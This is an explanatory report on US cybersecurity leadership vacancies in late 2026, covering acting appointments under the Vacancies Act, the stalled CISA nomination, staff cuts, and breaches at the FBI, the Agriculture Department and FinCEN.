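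A small office can still have influence if the president listens to its head, as seems to be the case with Clayton. Staff losses do more damage to routine work, such as checking whether dozens of departments have done what they agreed to do. Clayton also has two other demanding jobs, so he will have less time than Cairncross did to make up for missing staff.

### Why Davies could not act while the Senate considered her

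The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 sets the rules for temporarily filling a post that needs Senate confirmation. It begins at section 3345 of title 5 of the US Code and covers the White House offices, including ONCD. An acting official can come from one of three places:

1. The "first assistant", normally the office's top deputy, takes over automatically unless the president chooses someone else.
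2. The president can choose anyone whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, in any agency.
3. The president can choose a senior employee of the same agency who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

Davies and Clayton both qualified because the Senate had already confirmed them for other posts, Davies at the Pentagon and Clayton at ODNI.

Under Section 3345(b), once the president submits a person's nomination for a permanent post, that person usually cannot fill it in an acting capacity. The main exception is for someone who was the first assistant for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy. Without the rule, a president could put a nominee in charge of the office before the Senate voted.

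For years, presidents of both parties applied this rule only to first assistants who had taken over automatically. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017). Barack Obama had made Lafe Solomon acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board in 2010 and kept him in the role after nominating him for the permanent post in January 2011. SW General, an ambulance company facing a complaint from the board, argued that Solomon could not legally remain in the role after his nomination. The Court agreed by six votes to two and held that the rule covers anyone acting under section 3345.

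Davies had not been a deputy at ONCD, so the exception did not apply to her. But the rule takes effect only when the president submits the nomination, and Trump did not do that until 30 November. The Vacancies Act therefore allowed her to remain acting director for another eight days, and she could have been in charge when news of the breach came out. The White House may have wanted to avoid another handover a week later.

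Geller (2026), in *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*, presented the rule as the reason Trump turned to Clayton. This was Geller's own explanation, while the White House official cited in the article explained why Trump had nominated Davies. The rule explains why Davies had to give way, but not why the job went to Clayton, because hundreds of other Senate-confirmed officials were also eligible.

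The dispute about how Cairncross left also matters legally, because the act applies when an official "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the duties of the post and does not mention dismissal. Justice Department guidance from 1999 treats a fired official as "otherwise unable", so the act would apply whether Cairncross resigned or was fired. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. If a court ruled that the act does not cover dismissals and found that Trump had fired Cairncross, the act would not have authorised either Davies or Clayton to replace him. The practical risk is small, because the director gives far more advice than orders and people can seldom sue over advice.

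### How long Clayton can act

An acting official can normally serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy. If the vacancy arose on 19 November 2026, the days from then on add up as follows:

11 (November) + 31 (December) + 31 (January) + 28 (February) + 31 (March) + 30 (April) + 31 (May) + 17 (June) = 210

The period would therefore end on 17 June 2027, or on 16 June if 19 November counts as the first day. The starting date is slightly uncertain because a White House official said only that Cairncross "will be leaving", according to CBS News' *White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says* (2026), and Matishak wrote on 20 November that he "is leaving". If Cairncross formally stayed on for a few days, the period would end that many days later.

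Davies's nomination changes how long an acting official can serve. The White House published that day's list of nominations on 30 November in *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2026), and webindia123's *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate* (2026) reported that she was one of the ten people on it. An acting official can serve for as long as the nomination is pending. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the president withdraws it, a new 210-day period begins that day. A second nomination has the same effect, but a third does not extend the time.

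Under its rules, the Senate returns unconfirmed nominations to the president when a Congress ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trump would have to nominate Davies again if the Senate had not confirmed her by then. The table shows how long Clayton could serve as acting director in different cases, assuming the vacancy arose on 19 November.

| What happens to the nomination | Clayton could act until |
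|---|---|
| Trump never submits one | 17 June 2027 |
| The Senate confirms Davies | Davies takes office |
| The Senate returns it on 3 January 2027 and Trump does not submit another | 1 August 2027 |
| Trump submits a second one in January 2027 and the Senate returns it on 3 January 2028 | 31 July 2028 |

The June deadline no longer applies, because Trump has submitted a nomination. Even if the Senate had returned the nomination the next day, the new period would have run to the end of June. In the extreme case in the last row, a temporary arrangement could lawfully last more than a year and a half if the Senate and the president could not agree.

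In early December the Senate had not yet acted on Davies's nomination. It had received the nomination 34 days before the end of the Congress, with Christmas in between, and had taken about six months to confirm Cairncross in 2025. Hanson pointed out that from January Davies would need Democratic votes. But the Senate had confirmed her for the Pentagon job only about a year before, and the reports on her selection do not describe opposition like that faced by Trump's nominee for CISA.

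### What Clayton told the public

Clayton gave interviews to CNN, ABC and Fox News on the morning of 22 November, several hours before the news of his appointment. He appeared as DNI and AI czar, but discussed subjects that a national cyber director would handle. He warned on CNN of more interruptions and said on ABC that the outages were neither coordinated nor state-sponsored. On Fox, he warned that AI was giving malicious actors more powerful tools and that critical infrastructure would need upgrades, according to Isenstadt and Curi.

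He said much less about the break-ins. He played down incidents like the one at the FBI as common, but on ABC he declined to discuss the reported attacks on the FBI and the Agriculture Department. When he said no state was responsible, he meant only the outages, and the evidence supports him. But a viewer could easily have thought he meant everything that had gone wrong that month. Twelve days later, officials were blaming hackers tied to China for several of the break-ins.

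Clayton does not appear to have spoken publicly about the breach of his own office or announced any order in his new post. The lack of an order is not surprising, because the post gives him little power to issue one. He could also have acted as DNI without announcing it. His silence about the breach is harder to excuse, because explaining such incidents to the public is one of the more useful things a national cyber director can do.

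### Is it sensible for one person to hold these posts?

The administration mainly argues that the jobs overlap. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton's work as DNI and head of the SI Force already involved cybersecurity, and that he intended to serve only until the Senate confirmed Davies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said the administration was taking "a whole-of-government approach" to securing the country's digital infrastructure.

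This has some merit. The spy agencies know a good deal about who is attacking American networks, the SI Force deals with the technology that is making attacks easier, and ONCD is supposed to coordinate the response. Someone who runs all three does not have to wait for one office to brief another. But this helps only if that person has time to use what he learns, and Clayton still has to oversee the spy agencies.

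The former officials who spoke to Sabin were more critical. A former CISA official thought the shake-up could give Clayton more influence over cybersecurity decisions and concentrate authority in the White House. A former senior cyber official blamed constant turnover and said "we have no cyber leadership team in place". Another CISA official expected the administration to "cede the narrative back to the companies", leaving them to explain events to the public.

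Clayton was in charge and Davies was advising him, so the claim that there was no leadership team was an exaggeration. The criticism of turnover is stronger, because the office had three leaders in the second half of November, and Clayton's appointment made a third change likely as soon as the Senate confirmed Davies. Sabin's sources were also right that the government lacked a consistent public voice. Clayton's television interviews partly filled that gap, but an intelligence chief is an awkward choice for the role because his main job requires him to keep secrets that a cyber director often needs to share.

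Taking over ONCD gave Clayton few new formal powers, because the office was already in the White House and commands no other agency. The worry about concentrated authority therefore applies mainly to the influence he gained over cybersecurity policy and budgets. The appointment also gave the DNI a job inside the White House. When Congress created the post of DNI in 2004, it said the DNI must not be located within the Executive Office of the President, which kept the head of intelligence at some distance from the president's staff. It also barred the DNI from running the CIA or another intelligence agency at the same time. Neither rule clearly forbids a temporary job at ONCD, which is not an intelligence agency, but the arrangement is in tension with the first.

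### A breach of Clayton's own office

Sabin's article appeared around midday on 24 November and did not mention the breach, so the officials' comments were about the reshuffle in general. The breach raises a more specific problem, because Clayton runs one of the affected agencies and also coordinates cybersecurity policy for the whole government.

If investigators found that ODNI had ignored warnings about the system, the national cyber director would ordinarily be well placed to tell the president, press for changes and make sure other departments learned from the mistake. Clayton would have to do this when the office at fault was his own, ODNI. Even if he were honest, he might see the failure as smaller than an outsider would, and people would have reason to doubt him if he called it minor.

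The conflict has limits. Clayton had been DNI for only about three months, so he could blame any long-standing weakness on his predecessors. ODNI may have been only a user of the system, in which case another agency would bear more of the responsibility. He also cannot use the ONCD post to steer the FBI's investigation, and the inspector general who oversees the spy agencies reports to Congress as well as to the DNI.

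Clayton would have had a say in the response even if someone else had been acting cyber director, because an agency that suffers a breach always does. But the president has lost a second opinion from a cyber director with no stake in ODNI's reputation. Davies could offer one, since she came from the Pentagon, but as a senior adviser she works for Clayton. She could disagree with him as an equal only after the Senate confirmed her.

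## The missing permanent director at CISA

When the breach became public, CISA had been without a Senate-confirmed head for 22 months and ONCD for about five days. Jen Easterly, CISA's last confirmed director, left in January 2025 as Trump returned to office.

Trump first chose Sean Plankey, a former Energy Department official, to replace her. The Senate had not confirmed him by the end of 2025, and Trump renominated him in January, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump renominates Plankey to lead CISA* (2026). Plankey withdrew in April with the nomination still stalled, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump’s CISA pick rejects Jan. 6 as an 'attack'* (2026).

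Nick Andersen, previously head of CISA's cyber division, has been acting director since February 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security moved the previous acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, to another job. Gottumukkala had been the subject of several unflattering news stories, according to Defense One (2026). *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reported on 2 November that Andersen had won praise and that lawmakers and officials wanted to keep him, but Trump nominated someone else a week later.

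### What an acting director can do

An acting director can do most of a confirmed director's day-to-day work. Andersen can hire people, spend the money Congress provides, publish alerts and send staff to help a hacked department. The secretary of homeland security issues the orders that civilian agencies are legally required to follow, so the vacancy does not stop those either.

Andersen has a harder time starting anything that takes years, because other departments know that he could be gone in a few months and that a new director could drop his plans. *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump’s latest CISA nominee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that even before the confirmation hearing, people in the industry were asking whether the nominee would keep Andersen at all.

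The Vacancies Act also limits how long Andersen can use the title, and he may already have passed the limit. A new 210-day period began when Trump withdrew Plankey's second nomination. If Trump did so in April, when Plankey dropped out, the period ended between 28 October and 26 November, which fits Starks' remark on 2 November that Andersen's time was running out. The new nomination probably did not extend the period, because it was the third for the post.

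Even past the limit, Andersen could keep running CISA without the title of acting director, using powers the secretary delegates to him. Only duties reserved for the director would have to go to the secretary. Sabin was still calling him acting director on 24 November, and no legal challenge to Andersen's position has come to light.

### LoSapio's hearing

Trump nominated Michael LoSapio to direct CISA on 9 November, two days before the first outage. LoSapio is chief information security officer of Palantir, a data analytics company that works extensively with the US military. He joined the company in 2017 and ran its infrastructure and network security group, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026).

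The Senate's homeland security committee questioned him on 19 November, the day news broke that Cairncross was leaving ONCD. The hearing lasted less than an hour and also covered Trump's nominees to run the government's ethics office and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Johnson (2026) pointed out in *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* that senators had spent far longer on earlier nominees for the CISA job.

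LoSapio gave few details of his plans. He compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and offered the sound but generic advice that organisations should know what systems they have and whether they have patched them. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that he would not comment on the recent outages because he was "not inside" the agency. He did promise to bring the committee a "gap analysis" of what the cuts had left, and to ask for more money if the analysis supported it.

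LoSapio's answers about money were not very consistent. He predicted a "catastrophic" effect when Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked what would happen if Democrats refused to fund CISA. But when Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked about the cuts of the past two years, he said that as an outsider he could not assess them, although an outsider should find both questions about equally hard.

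Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, then asked about 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters forced their way into the Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. LoSapio said he did not believe it was an attack. He also refused to say who won the 2020 election, adding that his only involvement was voting for Trump. Other Trump nominees have given similar answers, including Don Berthiaume, who in June acknowledged violence at the Capitol but hesitated to call it an "attack".

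The question was more relevant to this job than to most. CISA helps protect voting systems, and Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs drew attention to election officials' statement that the 2020 vote was the most secure in American history. A future director may have to contradict the president on the same subject. Blumenthal told LoSapio that he had disqualified himself, and later told Sabin that LoSapio was "completely lacking" in the independence the job requires. Slotkin complained that LoSapio had not made the case for more resources to meet growing threats.

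A CISA spokesperson told Sabin that the agency fully supported LoSapio and that he had the technical expertise, leadership and experience for the job. The statement does not address Blumenthal's complaint, which was about independence, and an agency can be expected to praise the president's choice to run it. But LoSapio's career supports the claim about expertise, and his critics at the hearing mostly did not challenge it.

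### How a hold delays a vote

That afternoon Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said they would place holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

The Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent. The majority leader proposes to approve something, and if no senator objects, it passes with little or no debate. A hold tells the leadership that a senator would object, as MeriTalk explained when Wyden used the tactic against Plankey. It is a threat to use up time, and the majority can overcome it in these steps:

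1. The committee votes to send the nomination to the full Senate.
2. The leader files a motion to end debate, known as cloture, and the Senate waits until a day has passed in between.
3. A simple majority votes to end debate.
4. Senators can debate for up to two more hours, for a post at this level.
5. A simple majority confirms the nominee.

In 2025 Republicans also changed the procedure so that the Senate could confirm a long list of lower-ranking nominees in one vote. That makes a hold by a single Democrat much weaker. Plankey's nomination still failed at the end of that year after opposition from Wyden and three Republicans.

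Tillis is therefore the more serious obstacle. The 2024 elections gave Republicans 53 of the 100 seats, so his vote alone would not defeat LoSapio, but his opposition would make Republican leaders spend time on a dispute within their party. The Senate also had to pass a government funding bill and the annual defence bill before the end of the year, and Trump had sent it dozens of other nominees since the November elections.

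In a notice in the Congressional Record (2025), Wyden said he would object to Plankey's nomination until CISA released a report on the security of American phone companies. CISA could have ended that hold by publishing the report, but Wyden objects to LoSapio himself. According to Hilden, in *GOP senator’s defection imperils Trump’s last-minute nomination spree*, Wyden called him an "insurrectionist Palantir executive". "Insurrectionist" is an exaggeration, since denying that there was an attack is not the same as joining one, but it suggests that Wyden is not looking for a bargain.

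Hilden wrote that Tillis gave no explicit reason for his opposition. But Tillis called the question of whether there had been an attack on January 6 a binary one, according to The Dispute Index's *CISA nominee LoSapio says Jan. 6 was not an attack; senators react* (2026), and he announced his opposition shortly after the exchange. LoSapio's position on January 6 was fairly clearly the reason.

### Where the nomination stood in early December

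Matishak did not expect the committee to vote before the end of the Thanksgiving recess. By early December, there were no public reports that the committee had voted or that the White House had withdrawn the nomination.

Tillis, who is retiring, was blocking other nominees too. *Is Republican Sen. Thom Tillis Settling an Old Score* (Hearn, 2026) reports that after Tillis blocked a nominee to the Federal Communications Commission, John Thune, the majority leader, indicated that the Senate would not confirm her this Congress. Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reported on 4 December that Tillis had also refused to let the Senate rush through Eric Ueland, the GAO nominee who had appeared alongside LoSapio. Thune's response to the FCC case suggests that he would rather let a nomination lapse than fight Tillis over it, though neither case determines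 what will happen to LoSapio's.

If the Senate does not act by 3 January, Trump will have to nominate LoSapio again or find someone else. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, will chair the committee in the new Congress. Matishak expected LoSapio's work for Palantir, which has ties to the administration, to attract more scrutiny then. CISA could easily go well into 2027 without a confirmed director.

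### Staff lost and staff to come

CISA has lost more than 1,000 people during Trump's second term, about a third of its workforce, according to Matishak. An exact starting number is hard to find, but these figures imply that it was a little over 3,000:

1,000 ÷ ⅓ = 3,000

According to Johnson, Slotkin's question at the hearing referred to thousands of firings. That can hardly be right for CISA alone, since losing thousands of people would have emptied most of the agency, and many of those who left took buyouts rather than being fired.

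The agency is now hiring again. Andersen has said that about 400 candidates are in hiring or clearance and that he plans at least 600 more hires, Sabin reported. Together they would total about 1,000, roughly the number the agency lost. The table assumes that CISA began with 3,000 people, lost 1,000, and loses nobody else while it hires.

| New staff who arrive | Total staff | Share of starting number |
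|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 67% |
| 400 | 2,400 | 80% |
| 600 | 2,600 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

The bottom row is optimistic because some candidates will fail their checks or take other jobs, and existing staff will keep leaving. The 400 candidates may also count towards the roughly 600 jobs at CISA that Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, promised in late June to refill, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). If so, CISA would replace only about 60% of its losses.

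Hiring is also slow. Andersen said in September that about 250 people had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances. The November figure of 400 includes people at earlier stages of hiring, so the two numbers do not show how many had started work. A new employee also does not immediately replace an experienced one who knew whom to call at a water company.

Money could be CISA's next problem. Matishak wrote on 10 November that the administration had cut the agency's budget by billions, but on 19 November he wrote that it had cut millions. Johnson's figure of hundreds of millions is more plausible, since the agency's annual budget is about $3 billion. The White House has proposed cutting hundreds of millions more next year, which would make it harder to pay for 600 more people.

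### Andersen's priorities

On 2 November Andersen sent CISA's leaders a memo setting out the agency's goals for fiscal 2027, which began in October. His three top priorities include leading national cyber defence and focusing on the security of key infrastructure, according to *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026). He told senior leaders to keep the priorities in mind in every decision.

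CISA is to look for places where one kind of infrastructure depends dangerously on another, disrupt significant threats, and reduce weaknesses that many organisations share. Even a water plant with excellent security may stop pumping if hackers cut off its electricity. Someone who checks only the plant would miss this, so Andersen also listed the information CISA needs to reach its goals.

The memo predates both the outages and the reported breach, so it was not a response to either. It fits what followed fairly well, since airlines and banks were soon relying on backups while someone else repaired the failed systems. It also makes sense for an understaffed agency, which has to decide what work to leave undone.

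### Did the vacancy and the cuts weaken the response?

None of the officials who complained to Sabin about the turnover connected it to a particular breach. One former CISA official said the outages had exposed the administration's weakness in communicating about cybersecurity.

This argument has some merit, but CISA was not silent. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that Andersen spoke publicly about the failures on 17 November and said no cyberattack was tied to the grounding of flights. He also suggested that the rush of flaws found by AI had distracted people from preparing for ordinary breakdowns. A confirmed director could hardly have told the public much more at that stage.

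The staff cuts are more likely than the vacancy to have done damage. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican who will probably be the committee's senior Republican next year, wants CISA to help agencies find flaws, install fixes and choose what technology to buy. That work takes people, and unless those who left contributed little, CISA must do less or work more slowly with a third fewer staff.

CISA's records could show whether this happened, since they should include how long the agency took to publish a warning after learning of a flaw, and how long hacked departments waited for help, both before and after the cuts. If the waits grew, the cuts would be one explanation. Another would be that AI has produced many more flaws to deal with. An inspector general could distinguish between the two by checking whether particular requests went unanswered because a team had no one to send. No such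 evidence has come to light.

The link between the vacancy and the breach of the spy agencies' system is especially doubtful. CISA may have had no authority over that system, in which case its staff would not normally have checked it for weaknesses. CISA could still have warned everyone about Artex, but the FBI did that on 13 November, before the week in which Fox News' sources placed the break-in.

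In September Andersen blamed an older problem, saying that the country had made "a lot of really bad decisions" over decades and that its technical debt, the backlog of old systems that organisations have put off replacing, was overwhelming. He also wanted more staff. A bigger CISA would have had the same old systems to defend, though it might have found more of their flaws before hackers did. The Agriculture Department would be a better test than the CIA of whether the cuts mattered, because it clearly falls within CISA's remit.

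## Investigations at the FBI, the Agriculture Department and FinCEN

Between 19 and 24 November, the public also learned of break-ins at the Agriculture Department, the FBI and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity. These three agencies run services that farmers, police officers and banks depend on, while the spy agencies' system served intelligence analysts.

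### The Agriculture Department

On Monday 16 November, Chris Rottler, a technology manager in the Agriculture Department branch that runs farm programmes, emailed staff that the department's cybersecurity centre had "uncovered a security incident". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported on the email three days later in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*. It was not clear who had broken in or whether they had copied any data.

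Rottler wrote that staff had to reset many database passwords and that this was causing the outages, according to Inland News Today's *USDA cyber breach adds to growing US tech turmoil* (2026). An application that looks up a farmer's payments, for example, logs in to a database with a stored password. If that password changes, the application stops working until staff update it, so changing many passwords at once will break many applications. Much of the disruption therefore seems to have come from the response rather than the hackers. Officials may have known that the hackers had some of the passwords, or they may have reset them only as a precaution.

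The outages lasted for days. A source told ABC News that the farm branch had shut down its mapping, payment and contracting systems until further notice (*USDA hit with cyberattack*, 2026). Farmers could not use some tools for crop insurance and loss compensation, and employees had trouble checking loan applications.

Richard Fordyce, the under secretary in charge of the farm branch, confirmed the incident at a press event in Kansas City. He called it a "cyberthreat" and said it was not a "software update", according to the farm news service DTN. He expected most systems to be running again before the weekend.

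Fordyce's wording mattered because the administration had spent that week attributing outages at other organisations to updates and maintenance. He did not contradict those statements, but at least one government outage that week had followed a break-in. The department's staff had known this for two days when Clayton told a House committee that the outages appeared to be technical.

Ryan Marquardt, vice president of the Iowa Farmers Union, asked what information the hackers might have seen and when farmers could make and receive payments again. He pointed out that many farmers were selling grain and livestock, repaying loans and preparing to close their books for the year.

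The department has not publicly answered the question about information. Its own cybersecurity centre found the intrusion, and officials have not named an outside investigator. Under PPD-41, the FBI and CISA would be brought in if the incident counted as significant.

The only later finding came from anonymous officials, who reportedly told The New York Times in early December that the hackers had used Artex. The department has not confirmed it.

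On the day the breach became public, the GAO, Congress's watchdog, happened to publish a critical report on cybersecurity in the food sector. The Agriculture Department and the Food and Drug Administration had told the GAO that they lacked the staff and money for some of this work, and neither had rehearsed its response to a cyberattack on the sector since 2024. The report is only weak evidence about the breach because it covered the agencies' help to farms and food companies, not the security of the department's own databases.

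### The FBI's crime database

CNN reported on 20 November that hackers had broken into the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that the FBI maintains for police forces across the country. The next day, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), confirmed through one anonymous source that the FBI was investigating. Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026) cites sources who dated the attack to Thursday 19 November.

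The NCIC holds records on fugitives, missing people, criminal histories and stolen property. An officer who stops a car can use it to check whether another force wants the driver or has listed the car as stolen. *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) said the breach could affect local police and anyone who has ever been arrested or reported missing. No official has disclosed whose records the hackers reached.

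The harm also depends on whether the hackers could change records or only read them. Someone with read access could find out whether the police are looking for them. If they could also change records, they could delete a warrant, so that a wanted person drives away from a traffic stop, or add a false one and get an innocent person arrested. Nobody has reported any changes to the records. The FBI has not announced that it took the database offline either, and police forces would have noticed quickly if it had.

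Trump commented on the breach before the FBI did, telling Fox News by telephone on 21 November that he had just heard about it and that it was "not good". He then made light of it, saying that "maybe we will learn things that we would've never learned otherwise". Greig reported that Trump also said the breach might open investigative files about him to the public. The NCIC is unlikely to contain such files, because it mainly holds short records for officers to look up, not the evidence that agents gather in a case.

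Clayton said the next day that the FBI was dealing with the incident "in the ordinary course", The New York Times reported. The FBI had declined to comment to the Associated Press. Its director, Kash Patel, first took questions about the breach on 24 November, at a press conference on the government's campaign against scams. *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* (Starks, 2026) reports that Patel confirmed an active investigation but would not discuss who was responsible or what they had obtained.

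Patel said that the FBI was working with other agencies, which he did not name, and that it would eventually make "all the information public" through the Justice Department or in its dealings with Congress. The next details may therefore come from an indictment or a congressional hearing. But the FBI often briefs Congress behind closed doors, so what it tells Congress may not become public.

In the same answer, Patel claimed that intrusions were "down 36% based on FBI caseload" under Trump compared with Joe Biden's presidency. A caseload counts investigations, so it can fall because victims report less or agents take on fewer cases, even while hackers break into more systems. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) noted that companies that help hacking victims told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month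 than a year earlier. Those figures cover a much shorter period, so they do not disprove Patel's, but they are a better guide to what was happening in November.

The FBI is both the victim and the investigator. It has the right skills and would normally lead such an investigation. But its agents may have to establish whether their own colleagues left a known flaw unfixed, and the FBI decides how much of their findings to publish. The Justice Department's inspector general, who oversees the FBI, could look into the same question independently, but no such review has come to light.

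Several reports called the NCIC breach the FBI's second in recent months. In September, a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into the FBI's jobs website, defaced it and claimed to have stolen information on employees and applicants. Police later arrested several people. No official has connected ShinyHunters with the NCIC breach. In March, the FBI had also disclosed "suspicious activities" on an internal system with sensitive information about surveillance and investigations. If that incident counts as a breach, the NCIC breach is the FBI's third known breach of 2026.

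As with the Agriculture Department, the evidence that the hackers used an AI tool against the FBI comes from anonymous officials who spoke in early December. If the officials were right and the attack took place on 19 November, hackers used Artex against the FBI six days after the FBI had warned others about it. Patel has not confirmed this.

### FinCEN

Banks, credit unions, brokerages and casinos must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Investigators use the reports to trace money laundering and terrorist financing. FinCEN also keeps a register of beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company.

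The first sign of trouble came on 18 November, when the service that large filers use to send reports in automated batches stopped working, according to Constantin (2026), in *FinCEN hack*. FinCEN posted an alert about the disruption two days later. On the evening of 24 November, it put a new notice at the top of its filing website, disclosing "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems". The Verge reported the notice first, and ABC News' *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems* (2026) quoted the same wording.

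FinCEN said it had taken some systems offline as a precaution, but did not name them. The filing website kept running, with some services unavailable. A telephone hotline for banks that need to get urgent information to law enforcement also kept running, according to Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*.

FinCEN also gave filers until 30 December to submit reports due between 18 November and 29 December. The extension covers institutions that were using the batch service on 18 November, companies due to report their beneficial owners, and people who have to update an identification number issued by FinCEN. Banks must still watch for suspicious transactions.

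The extension could slow some investigations. A bank normally has 30 days to report a suspicious transaction after detecting it, so a report due on 18 November would concern something the bank noticed around 19 October. If the bank uses all the extra time, the delay is:

30 days (normal limit) + 42 days (18 November to 30 December) = 72 days

Most banks will probably file sooner, and the hotline is there for urgent cases. But money can travel a long way in ten weeks.

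On 25 November, the day after the notice, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the FBI and CISA were involved in the investigation. The spokesperson said investigators had so far found no evidence of a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act or beneficial ownership databases.

This was the most reassuring on-the-record statement from any affected agency, and it would matter a great deal if it held up. Banks may not tell customers that they have reported them, so a stolen copy of the database could show criminals which of their transactions had attracted attention. But investigators had hardly begun, and early findings often change as investigators read more of the records. The finding also covers only two databases. Reports pass through other systems on their way there, and hackers could in principle copy them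 in transit. FinCEN has not disclosed whether the hackers reached the batch service, or whether the intrusion caused its failure.

No one has claimed responsibility. American officials have blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for earlier breaches at the Treasury. Prosecutors charged twelve Chinese nationals over a 2024 breach in which the hackers got into computers used by Janet Yellen, then the treasury secretary. That history makes China a reasonable suspect, but it is not evidence about this intrusion. No official has reported that the hackers used an AI tool against FinCEN.

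### Why FinCEN told the public

The table compares what each victim had disclosed by early December. "Anonymous" means the information came only from officials or other people whom reporters did not name.

| Victim | How the public learned | Statement on the record | Taken offline | Data exposed | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, ODNI and NGA | Leak, 24 November | None | Not disclosed | Unclassified, no details | Artex (anonymous) |
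| FBI | Leak, 20 November | Patel confirmed an investigation | Nothing announced | Not disclosed | Artex (anonymous) |
| Agriculture Department | Leaked email, 19 November | Fordyce called it a "cyberthreat" | Payment, mapping and contracting systems | Not disclosed | Artex (anonymous) |
| FinCEN | Its own notice, 24 November | Notice and spokesperson | Some systems, not named | No evidence of a breach of two main databases | None reported |

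FinCEN was the only one of the four to announce its own breach. It had little choice but to tell its users that something was wrong, because part of its filing system had stopped working and the law requires them to file reports by fixed dates. A bank that missed a deadline could face penalties. Only FinCEN could excuse a late filing, and thousands of institutions would need to know about an extension to use it.

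The analysts who use the open-source intelligence system are government employees or contractors, and their managers can tell them about a problem privately. Outsiders don't rely on the system to meet legal deadlines. A public announcement would also reveal something to foreign governments about how the agencies work, and perhaps alert the hackers that someone had noticed them.

The 2014 law on federal computer security provides for notice to Congress and to the people whose information hackers obtained in a data breach, but it does not require a general announcement to the public. The head of a spy agency can delay the notice to individuals for national security reasons. The attorney general can also delay it to protect a criminal investigation, which may be part of what Patel meant when he said the FBI had released what it was "permitted" to release.

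FinCEN has not explained why it disclosed the break-in. Its duty to its users does not fully account for the disclosure, because it could have told them about the outage and the new deadlines without mentioning hackers, as it did in the extension order, which refers only to a service disruption. FinCEN may have decided that banks would find out anyway, or that they needed to know to protect their own connections to its systems.

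The Agriculture Department fits this explanation less well. Farmers needed its systems as much as banks needed FinCEN's, yet the department told its own staff on a Monday and the public learned of the breach from reporters on Thursday. One difference is that a farmer waiting for a payment does not need a formal order from the department to stay within the law. The FBI had even less need to make a public statement, because police forces could apparently keep using the database. These differences have little to do with how sensitive the data was. The breach of a police database could do more harm than a failure of FinCEN's batch service, but only the batch service's failure was visible to outsiders.

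If the Agriculture Department concludes that the intruders obtained data, its 30-day deadline for notifying Congress would fall around 16 December.

### Have investigators linked the breaches?

No official has publicly linked any of the four breaches to another. When FinCEN posted its notice, Otto found it unclear whether the FinCEN breach was related to the one at the CIA and ODNI. The Associated Press found no immediate sign that the FBI breach was related to the month's outages.

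Anonymous officials told The New York Times in early December that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of the intrusions. They reportedly linked Artex to all four intrusions except FinCEN's. These links do not establish a single campaign, because two Chinese contractors could attack two American agencies in the same week without knowing about each other, and Artex was by then too common to tie one break-in to another.

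In a statement on AI tools, CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous" incidents in which hackers used agentic offensive frameworks against civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were involved. FinCEN could be one of them, but CISA has not named any.

The timing looks suspicious, since four breaches became public in six days. It is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that breaches of federal agencies become public six times a month on average, each independently of the others. A six-day period would then contain 1.2 of them on average, and the chance of four or more in any particular period would be about 3.4%. But a year has about 60 such periods, so the chance that at least one of them contains four or more is:

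1 − (1 − 0.034)⁶⁰ ≈ 87%

At three breaches a month instead of six, the chance falls to about 18%. These rates are illustrative, but a cluster like November's would not be very surprising even if every attacker worked alone.

The breaches could also have surfaced together without a common attacker. Hackers everywhere had gained better tools in the preceding months, and newly discovered flaws gave them more ways in. The FBI's warning about Artex on 13 November may have led agencies to search their networks and find intruders who had been there for some time. After a week of outages, reporters were asking every agency about its computers, and officials had more reason to answer than in a quieter month.

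Most of the reported dates are when the public learned of a breach, not when hackers got in. Sources have dated the FBI attack to 19 November, and Fox News placed the spy agencies' breach on the same day. The Agriculture Department had found intruders by 16 November. FinCEN has not disclosed when hackers entered its systems.

Other kinds of attackers, such as ShinyHunters, also targeted the government that autumn. In October, Nextgov reported that activists calling themselves the Department of Peace claimed to have leaked Homeland Security personnel records, and that officials suspected Iran was behind attacks on freezers at military bases.

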